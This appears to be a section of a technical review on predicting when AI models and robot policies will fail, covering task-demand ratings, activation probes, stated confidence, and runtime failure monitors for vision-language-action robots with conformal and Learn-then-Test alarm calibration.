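Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the embedding with ratings of what makes a question hard. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, volume makes an exercise with ten easy additions harder than one with a single addition, because a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

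A 19th number, unguessability, records how likely a random guess is to be wrong. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rating, using written descriptions of each level with three sample questions per level. To check its ratings, the researchers had five people rate a sample and reach a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus. It then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers ran 15 language models on all of them.

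A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To find it, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring, calculate the success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve to those rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should get more than half of the level-3 questions right and fewer than half at level 5. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used to fit this curve. If someone repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, that average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

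The Sally–Anne test shows how the ratings work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The model has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A model with an ability of 2 in understanding other minds would probably fail, however good it was at arithmetic.

The paper also gives an example in which a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4, so the prediction is failure. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. Comparing each ability with its demand also gives a reason for the predicted failure, which an embedding can't do.

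Zhou and colleagues got their main accuracy results by training classifiers on the 19 numbers, rather than comparing the numbers by hand in this way. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They compared this classifier with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

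| Test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama for ranking questions, but they were better on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the embedding-based assessor fell from 0.852 on familiar tasks to 0.398 on new benchmarks, so it tended to give the questions GPT-4o would get right a lower chance of success than the ones it would get wrong. The AUROC of the assessor that used demand ratings fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. At least some of the poor results on unfamiliar questions therefore come from the choice of features and not from the language models. However, the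 fine-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison than these simple word embeddings, and the gap between it and the ratings is much smaller.

The ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities than the fine-tuned Llama. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with about 4 and 12 for Llama. An operator who wants to act only when the chance of success is above 90% needs accurate probabilities, so calibration may matter more than the small differences in AUROC.

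Training an assessor on the ratings took four seconds per language model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But GPT-4o must first rate every new question on 19 dimensions. Paying for those ratings makes sense if the assessed model is expensive to run or its mistakes have serious consequences, but probably not for a small, cheap model.

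The method worked less well on the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5. They propose extending the scales to 10 and beyond. Models have improved much since o1, so the published questions are probably even less useful for predicting where current ones fail. GPT-4o also may not be able to judge the difficulty of questions far beyond its own ability.

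*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). A press release, AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, claims "around 90% accuracy" in predicting whether a model will solve a new task. Such accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model succeeds. The AUROC figures are more modest but more informative. In the 2025 paper, o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have been 84.3% accurate with an AUROC of 0.5.

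### Reading the activations before the first word

A language model breaks its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. The model produces the first token of its answer from the list for the last token of the prompt, so any early information about whether the answer will be correct might be found in that list.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested this on 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with a model of 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. He built and tested the probe as follows:

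1. He ran the model over each prompt without letting it write anything, and saved the 2,560 numbers for the last token at each of the top eight layers.
2. He let the model write its program and ran the unit tests. It passed on 40.1% of the problems at the first attempt.
3. He compressed the 2,560 numbers into a smaller set that kept 95% of their variation, and fitted a logistic regression to predict pass or fail.
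4. He trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the other 20%, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

If a researcher tries eight layers and reports the one that does best on the test problems, the result will look too good, because the test problems influenced the choice of layer. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer with only the training portion of each split, before using the test problems. The average AUROC was 0.881.

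A probe could score well just by detecting prompt length, since longer problem descriptions tend to go with harder problems. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers, and subtracted the line. If a number tends to rise by 0.2 for every 100 tokens, the subtraction removes that rise, and the probe has to use whatever is left. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842.

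So the probe detects more than length, but length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a two-line problem can be very hard. Di Cicco's baseline did not include LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard labels. The assessors that Zhou and colleagues built from demand ratings had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88 on familiar tasks without access to the models' activations, although on different questions. A probe that scores 0.84 on code may therefore be measuring little more than how hard the problem is.

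A probe could also do well by predicting which programs would be long, because Di Cicco stopped the model after 1,024 new tokens, and a program that needed more would fail even if the model was on the right track. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that many school mathematics answers first marked as failures had been cut off by the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers counted as correct. When the limit was raised to 448, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct.

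Di Cicco's data give one good reason to want an early warning, because retrying rarely worked for this model on these problems. He let the model try again up to four times after a failure and showed it the error messages, but it solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had failed at first.

### The model's prospects or the question's difficulty?

If a probe detects only that a question is hard, it can still help an operator decide which questions to leave out. But it has no advantage over an assessor that anyone could build without access to the model's internals. It would rank questions in much the same order for every model, so it would be less useful for choosing the best model for each question. It also couldn't tell a good attempt at a question from a bad one.

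To distinguish between the two explanations, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some ask about well-known facts, some about events after the model's training data ended, and some about older but obscure facts. One obscure question asks who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the smallest model confidently named someone else. Without the obscure questions, the model would know nearly all the older facts, so a probe that only detected recent years in the questions would appear to detect whether the model knew the answer.

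He then trained four classifiers that had no access to the activations. The first used the words of the question. The second used features such as the question's length and the year it mentioned, the third added the subject area, and the fourth added whether the question was well known, obscure or recent. He credited a probe only with its accuracy beyond that of the best of these four. This is a much tougher standard than raw accuracy, because the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed to give a correct answer to 70% of the questions, so always predicting failure would have been 70% accurate.

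On that model, the probe on the last prompt token beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all questions and by 3.0 points on the older facts, but it was 2.5 points worse than the baseline on the obscure facts. The scores varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data. Kazei gave the probe a slight advantage by reporting its best result out of 29 sets of activations. Repeated resampling supported the small gain over all questions, but the results within the narrower groups were consistent with no gain.

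This is strong evidence against taking a high probe score at face value, but it isn't conclusive for all models. On two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refuses far more questions, so its probe might simply be predicting refusals, but when Kazei removed them, the gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. A Llama probe trained on one set of questions kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when he tested it on another set, while the probes on the other two models lost theirs.

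Kazei's best guess is that the difference comes from training. Meta taught its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on the other models mention nothing similar. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Testing Kazei's guess would require training the same model with and without the refusal training.

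Kazei's probes were better at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Google's Gemma 2 2B. He argues that this is expected because a refusal depends on the model itself, so its activations must contain information about it. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model may contain no trace of that. Unfortunately, operators have less need to predict refusals, which are obvious when they happen and do little harm.

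He also tried to turn wrong answers into refusals by pushing Qwen's activations in the direction the probe had found. He used a push nearly as large as the activations and tested it on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. The model began 29 of its new responses with the wording of a refusal, but only nine (30%) ended as refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. The same push also spoiled 13 of 30 correct answers (43%). With those results, the safeguard is not worth having in most settings.

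Better evidence may appear once the model has started to reason. Kirin used a probe to read the activations of a model with 2.6 billion parameters while it worked on logic puzzles, where it had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In his earlier tests, he let the probe read everything before the line headed "final answer". But he found that 56% of the readable answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe in that position may be checking an answer instead of predicting one.

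He therefore repeated the test with only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded attempts that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. The probability the model assigned to its own tokens, a common measure of confidence, had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. On this evidence alone, the activations seem to contain information that the text does not.

But when Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, to read the same 48 tokens, it roughly matched the probe, scoring 0.770. That result depended on how he graded the attempts. When he used each attempt's first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe stayed at 0.777. Other text-based predictors also did worse than the probe. Still, the text alone can contain much of the predictive information, and a weak text-based baseline will make a probe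 look better than it is. The same caution applies to Kazei's large gains for Llama, since he built his baselines by hand and thinks a general text classifier could probably get more out of the questions.

Difficulty was the other part of the explanation. The number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new puzzles and fixed his analysis before generating any answers. A baseline that used six facts about the puzzle and the token probabilities scored 0.681, the probe scored 0.683, and the two combined scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe may add nothing. The baseline was strict because it included which option was correct, which no operator would know about a new question.

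The best test compares two attempts at the same puzzle, one right and one wrong, which keeps the difficulty identical. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it can't be detecting difficulty alone. However, a simple classifier based on word counts did so in 75%. In most pairs, the wrong attempt also settled on its answer sooner, and the probe worked well only in those pairs. It seems to have learned to detect a tendency to rush, because in a larger set of 237 pairs it picked the correct attempt 76% of the time when the wrong one settled sooner and 52% of the time otherwise.

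Even this modest result did not carry over to school mathematics, where the figure was 53%, or to an earlier version of the same model, where it was 57%. Neither figure is clearly better than chance. Kirin also found that on the logic puzzles, activations at the end of the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty. Di Cicco and Kazei both used activations from that position.

Task difficulty and visible wording seem to explain most of what probes have detected before a model answers, with Llama 3.2 3B as the main exception. Di Cicco's result could be another, but confirming that would require repeating the experiment with difficulty in the baseline. All of these models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may contain more information about whether they will succeed. An operator considering a probe for a particular model can test its value by first training an assessor on the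 task text, then measuring how much the probe adds.

### Asking the model for its own estimate

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed is much easier than reading its activations, and it also works with models whose weights are secret. In the test on open conjectures, the chances stated beforehand were far too high but still helped to pick which conjectures to try. GPT-4.1's stated confidence in its decisions was a weaker guide.

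A model's stated confidence is different from the probability it assigns to the words it writes. That probability is available only after the model has started writing, and it mostly reflects how fluent the text is. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest. Its five most confident false answers averaged about 0.95. Its refusals also scored high, because their wording was predictable.

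The dispute about difficulty also applies to stated confidence. A model may state low confidence based only on signs that the question is hard, without any information about its own abilities. Even then, it seems to adjust too little for difficulty, which would explain why *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models went from underconfident to overconfident as the questions got harder.

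Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a 2024 study of more than 100 language-model tasks in which outside assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. They also describe work from 2022 in which larger models were better at predicting their own results but had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of question, much as assessors do.

None of these figures show how much stated confidence would improve the predictions of an assessor that already has the demands of the task. Finding out should take little extra work. Anyone who wants to use stated confidence already has to collect past outcomes, to learn how often a particular model succeeds when it states 80% confidence. An assessor can be trained on the same outcomes, with the model's stated confidence as an additional input.

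## Warning during a task, and setting the alarm threshold

Once a robot has started a task, a monitor can update its risk score at every step, using evidence about how the attempt is going. Someone has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) need such a monitor because they often fail at unfamiliar tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but only 30–60% at new ones. The paper introduces a monitor, also called SAFE, in which a small network turns the VLA's internal activations into a failure score. SAFE trains on successful and failed runs of several tasks, in the hope that the signs of failure will be similar in new tasks. In four simulated settings, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.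 Scores based on the probabilities of the VLA's own output tokens did little better than guessing.

These AUROCs use the highest score from the whole run, so a score that rises only after the robot has dropped the cup still counts as a successful detection. In the paper's examples of failures on a real robot, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper or the robot had frozen, so it detected the failure too late to save the attempt. SAFE also compares average alarm times with hand-marked failure times and concludes that some alarms might come before the failure, but it does not count how many.

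VLA-TuG, the probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, is designed to raise the alarm by the time a failure begins.

### How VLA-TuG scores a run

Each time the VLA plans a short sequence of movements, VLA-TuG takes the activations from one of the VLA's layers and averages them separately over the main camera image, the wrist camera image, and the written instruction. Each average is a list of 2,048 numbers, and together they form one list of 6,144.

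One such list can't show that the robot has been hovering over the same spot for ten seconds. VLA-TuG therefore feeds the lists into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a 256-number summary of the run so far at every step.

Three small networks then use the summary. The first computes the failure score, between 0 and 1. The second gives a probability to each of ten types of failure, such as picking the wrong object, failing to grasp the right one, or getting stuck. The third, included to help training, learns to match the summary to a short description of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". Removing it made no consistent difference to early detection.

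The probe takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, while the robot spends 400 milliseconds on each sequence of movements in the main simulations. Training the probe takes about seven seconds. The main practical restriction is that VLA-TuG needs access to the VLA's activations.

### Training only on the steps before the mistake

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot knocks over a bottle at step 30 of a 50-step run, the last 20 steps show a bottle that is already on its side. A network can do well on those steps by learning to recognise fallen bottles, which doesn't help it predict that a bottle is about to fall.

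For a 50-step run that has failed by step 30, VLA-TuG labels steps 1 to 30 as failure and leaves out the last 20. Those 20 steps show a run that has already failed, so labelling them as successes would give the network contradictory examples. VLA-TuG labels every step of a successful run as success.

This requires an onset time for every failed run. Google's Gemini model estimated these times from video for about one cent per failed run. To see how much the results depended on the exact times, the developers moved every onset one or two seconds later and recalculated the scores. VLA-TuG's rank among the methods did not change in the main simulations.

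Those simulations use LIBERO-X, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The researchers selected 218 tasks and recorded 2,180 runs, of which 1,258 failed. They held out tasks in three ways. "New tasks" can be similar to training tasks, "new combinations" combine familiar elements in a new way, and "new skills" require a kind of action missing from the training data, such as pushing a button.

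To measure early detection, they plotted the share of failures caught by the onset against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The score is the average height of that curve for false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that chose runs at random and raised an alarm at the start of each would score 20. The results on unseen tasks were as follows:

| Held-out tasks | VLA-TuG | VLA-TuG trained on every step | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
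|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.2 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| New combinations | 47.0 | 31.3 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| New skills | 39.0 | 21.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |

The SAFE-LSTM version of SAFE uses a recurrent network, while SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the results. VLA-TuG does 1% worse than SAFE-LSTM on new tasks, 14% better on new combinations and 30% better on new skills. These are relative changes, so the 30% is a gain of 8.9 points.

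The second column has the clearest evidence for pre-onset training, because it compares the same network trained with different labels. Training on every step of the failed runs reduced the score on new skills from 39.0 to 21.6, barely better than random alarms. The labels made less difference on LIBERO-10, a smaller benchmark.

The case for VLA-TuG over SAFE is weaker. VLA-TuG has a large lead over both versions of SAFE only on new skills. SAFE-MLP beat it on new tasks and was less than a point behind on new combinations. On a real robot arm with eight tasks, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM 25.1, and moving the onsets one second later put SAFE-LSTM ahead. Both methods also get much worse on unfamiliar tasks. In the experiments that included new skills, VLA-TuG scored 67.8 on new runs of familiar tasks and 39.0 on the new skills.

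Early alarms may also reflect the difficulty of the task. VLA-TuG learns to classify every step before the onset as a failure, including the first, so it could do well by giving hard tasks a high score from the start. An alarm at the first step counts as early, even if the robot has not yet done anything that would distinguish a bad attempt from a good one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compares language-model agents' runs of the same task, whereas VLA-TuG's early-detection score pools runs of different tasks. The LIBERO-X data has an average of ten runs per task, so a same-task comparison should be possible for tasks with both successful and failed runs. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear how much of VLA-TuG's warning comes from the attempt and how much from the task.

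### What is about to go wrong?

The researchers tested how well VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure on LIBERO-X. They merged the rarest types, leaving seven, and gave each type equal weight when calculating accuracy. When VLA-TuG first raised an alarm during an unseen task, its top prediction had an accuracy of 20–26%, compared with 14% for a random guess. Its top three predictions included the true type 56–60% of the time, compared with 43% for three random guesses.

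The VLA-TuG paper reports that the probe's top three choices improve by up to 44% on a baseline that always names the three most common types, but that baseline does worse than random guessing on new skills (39%). On unseen tasks with the real robot, the probe's first choice was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five remaining types.

The paper suggests preparing for the most dangerous of the three candidate failure types. This is sensible if one of them could hurt somebody, but three is nearly half of the seven types. If several types require a full stop, the robot may stop at most alarms, and predicting the type will add little.

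### Turning a score into an alarm

Conformal calibration uses past successful runs to find a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

The simplest version, max-conformal calibration, records the highest score that each successful run reached. With n successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these maximum scores, where

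k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine successful runs have these maximum scores:

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55, 0.72

For a false-alarm rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.55. The value from a tenth successful run is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions: below the first of the nine values, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above the ninth. Two of those positions are above 0.55, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10.

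Nine successful runs are too few to set a usable threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, because k would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, and there is no tenth value. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

The calculation uses whole runs because one crossing at any step is enough to stop the robot. If a successful run had 50 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Real scores change gradually, so the steps aren't independent, but false alarms still accumulate over a run. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared thresholds set separately for each moment with thresholds set for the whole run. For one monitor, the separate thresholds gave much earlier alarms but lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without a false alarm) from 0.74 to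 0.62.

SAFE handles this with functional conformal calibration, which varies the threshold during the run. The threshold follows the average score of successful runs, plus a margin wide enough that a successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. This suits scores that build up over time, like SAFE-MLP's, because a fixed threshold would tend to flag any long run.

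All of these methods assume that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, which means that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. This is why the tenth run in the example is equally likely to fall into each position. Independent runs of the same robot on the same mix of tasks are exchangeable. A new task breaks the assumption, and different lighting, a worn gripper or an update to the VLA can break it too. The alarm can also break it, because if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns which of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The successful runs left for the next calibration will all have low scores, so the new threshold will be too low and cause more false alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to detect failures when conditions change after calibration.

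Conformal calibration also gives no guarantee about missed failures, because it uses only successful runs. A score unrelated to failure would get a valid threshold for a 20% false-alarm rate and catch about 20% of failures.

### Controlling missed failures as well

VLA-TuG's developers wanted a limit on both kinds of error, so they used a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate α, a minimum early detection rate β, and a small probability δ that the guarantee is wrong. Learn-then-Test then looks for thresholds with

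P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β, for every accepted threshold) ≥ 1 − δ

If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model. If the model is poor, probably no threshold will pass.

The method first assumes that a threshold breaks one of the limits, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that assumption very unlikely. Suppose the limits are a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and an early detection rate of at least 50%. On 20 successful and 20 failed runs, one threshold gives no false alarms and misses 5 failures.

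- If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms in 20 successes would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.
- If the true early detection rate were 50%, the chance of missing 5 or fewer of 20 failures would be about 2.1%.

The larger of these, 2.1%, is the p-value for the threshold. The threshold passes because this is below δ = 10% and there is only one threshold to test. With two false alarms, the first figure would be about 21%. The threshold would then fail even though its observed false-alarm rate, 10%, would be half the limit, because the evidence would be too weak to rule out a lucky sample.

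Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. VLA-TuG's developers tested 181. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.06% for each threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which goes through the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first one that fails. Because of the stopping rule, every test can use the full δ of 10%.

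That works well if the safe thresholds are at one end of the range. Here, very low thresholds give too many false alarms and very high ones miss too many failures, so the safe ones are somewhere in the middle. The developers therefore started 40 sequences at different places and gave each one 0.25% of the error probability. From the thresholds that passed, they chose the one that caught the most failures early. This choice doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee covers all the accepted thresholds together.

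Showing that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 20%, at the 0.25% significance level, requires at least 27 successful runs without a false alarm. The real robot experiments had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs each, so Learn-then-Test could not have certified any threshold at that rate. For a 10% limit, a threshold must raise no false alarms if the calibration set has 66 successful runs, and at most one if it has 90.

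### What the guarantees were worth on new tasks

The VLA-TuG paper repeats the LIBERO-X experiment 14 times, splitting the data differently each time: three splits have new tasks, three have new combinations and eight have new skills. For each false-alarm limit, the paper looks for the highest early detection rate that Learn-then-Test can certify together with that limit in at least half of the 14 experiments. It compares Learn-then-Test with max-conformal calibration of the same probe.

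| False-alarm limit | Certified early detection rate | Experiments with a certificate | Limit met on unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test | Limit met on unseen tasks, max-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | 7 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
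| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

For limits of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test gave no certificate in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. When it did give one, the false-alarm rate and the early detection rate always met their limits on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate met its limit in 40–86% of the certified experiments, compared with at most 21% of experiments for max-conformal calibration. The early detection rate met its limit in 57–90% of the certified experiments.

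Learn-then-Test did better, but the comparison favours it. Max-conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate on average over many calibration sets, so individual experiments should exceed the limit fairly often. On familiar tasks it met the 20% limit in only 57% of experiments, but its average false-alarm rate was 19.2%, as intended. Learn-then-Test aims to keep 90% of thresholds within the limits, so it has to choose more cautious ones. Its results also exclude the experiments in which it could not certify anything, which may have been the harder ones.

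Learn-then-Test's extra caution seems to explain most of its advantage on unseen tasks. With a 20% limit, it averaged 15.5% false alarms on those tasks and caught 37.0% of failures early. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% limit did almost the same, with 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% of failures caught early. An operator who expects conditions to change could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing a stricter conformal limit. Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks, because those runs aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. With a 50% limit, even Learn-then-Test gave false alarms in 59% of successful runs.

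Some certificates are also very weak. A monitor that raised an alarm on a random 15% of runs would meet the requirements of the certificate for the 15% limit, because its false-alarm rate and early detection rate would both be 15%. VLA-TuG did much better in practice, catching 39% of failures early on familiar tasks with 5% false alarms, but the calibration data were not sufficient to prove this.

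The more lasting benefit of Learn-then-Test is that it can return no threshold, which shows the operator before deployment that the monitor, or the amount of data, can't support the required error rates. Max-conformal calibration will usually return a threshold even if the monitor misses most failures.

### How often is an alarm right?

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely the run is to fail. This depends on the share of all runs that fail and on the monitor's two error rates, which are the share of failures it doesn't catch early and the share of successful runs in which it raises a false alarm. For a monitor that catches 60% of failures early and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs, the error rates are 40% and 20%.

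If 30% of runs fail, 1,000 runs contain 300 failures and 700 successes. The monitor raises 180 correct alarms (60% of 300) and 140 false ones (20% of 700), so about 56% of its alarms (180 of 320) are correct. If only 2% of runs fail, there are 20 failures and 980 successes. The monitor then raises 12 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so about 6% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

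P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

These examples ignore late alarms on failed runs. Counting them would raise the figures somewhat, so the formula gives a lower limit if d is the early detection rate. Learn-then-Test provides a minimum for d and a maximum for f, and so a minimum for the probability that an alarm is right. Conformal calibration alone can't provide that last minimum, because it gives no minimum for d.

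For VLA-TuG, this minimum share of correct alarms was between 58% and 71%, depending on the false-alarm limit. It held in every certified experiment on familiar tasks and in 70–100% of those on unseen tasks. But about 58% of the LIBERO-X runs failed, so an alarm raised at random would also be right about 58% of the time. With the limits that gave the 71% figure (at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection), the minimum would fall to about 3% for a robot that fails in 2% of its runs.

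A robot that fails less often therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate to keep the same share of alarms correct. With 2% failures and a 60% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.2% for half of the alarms to be right. Showing that a threshold achieves this rate takes hundreds of successful runs, far more than the 66 to 90 in VLA-TuG's calibration sets. Even an alarm that is right 6% of the time can be worth having if checking takes little effort and a failure would do serious harm. How to decide whether an alarm is worth having, and whether acting on it helps, both depend on the available responses.

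### Scoring a movement before the robot makes it

VLA-TuG uses the VLA's activations from its camera images and instruction, but not the movements the VLA has planned. When a gripper is next to a cup, one movement might pick the cup up and another might knock it over, and the current image doesn't show which movement is coming.

ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues developed, scores the predicted result of the planned movement. It does this in two stages:

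1. A detector learns from successful and failed runs to reduce the camera images to a short list of numbers, and to compute a risk score from that list.
2. A predictor takes the current list and the planned movements, and predicts what the list will be after the robot has carried them out. The detector's scoring network then computes a risk score from the predicted list.

ReAP raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted score crosses its threshold. The predictor looks one control step ahead for OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and ten steps ahead for the other policies. It does not have to generate an image of the future, and it adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the robot policy takes.

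ReAP doesn't need onset times for training. In a failed run, its target score rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. This addresses the problem in SAFE's labels by giving early steps a low target, whereas VLA-TuG leaves out the late steps. Liu and colleagues retrained SAFE-MLP with these rising targets. The retrained model raised alarms earlier, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Nobody has yet compared the rising targets directly with VLA-TuG's pre-onset labels.

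The main measure in the ReAP tests gives a monitor more credit for catching a failure earlier in the run, and also gives credit for raising no alarm during a successful run. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.5. In simulations with OpenVLA, ReAP scored 0.70 and the next best method, SAFE-MLP, scored 0.62. ReAP also had the highest score with three other robot policies.

To check that the predictor used the planned movements, the researchers replaced them with movements from another attempt at the same task. The predictor's score fell from 0.68 to 0.62. A version trained without any information about the movements scored 0.52. This is good evidence that the planned movements contain information about the risk beyond what is in the current image.

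How much prediction adds to detection depends on the robot policy. In one test with OpenVLA, 75 runs failed. The detector and predictor both flagged 41 of them, the predictor alone flagged 17, the detector alone flagged 4, and neither flagged 13. In a similar test with another VLA, π₀, the predictor alone flagged 4 of 60 failures and the detector alone flagged 9.

The OpenVLA test also shows that combining alarms can increase false alarms. Each threshold had a false-alarm target of 15%, but ReAP raised false alarms in 21 of the 75 successful runs, or 28%. Two alarms that each go off in 15% of successful runs can together go off in up to 30% of them. To keep the total at 15%, an operator would have to calibrate the combined alarm or set a stricter target for each alarm.

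On average, ReAP raised the alarm before the failure onset, by about 8% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 5% with π₀. SAFE-MLP raised it after the onset, by about 5% and 2% respectively. These averages leave out missed failures, and with π₀ ReAP caught fewer failures than SAFE-MLP (about 47 of 60, compared with 51). The onset times are also approximate, because a fairly small vision-language model estimated them.

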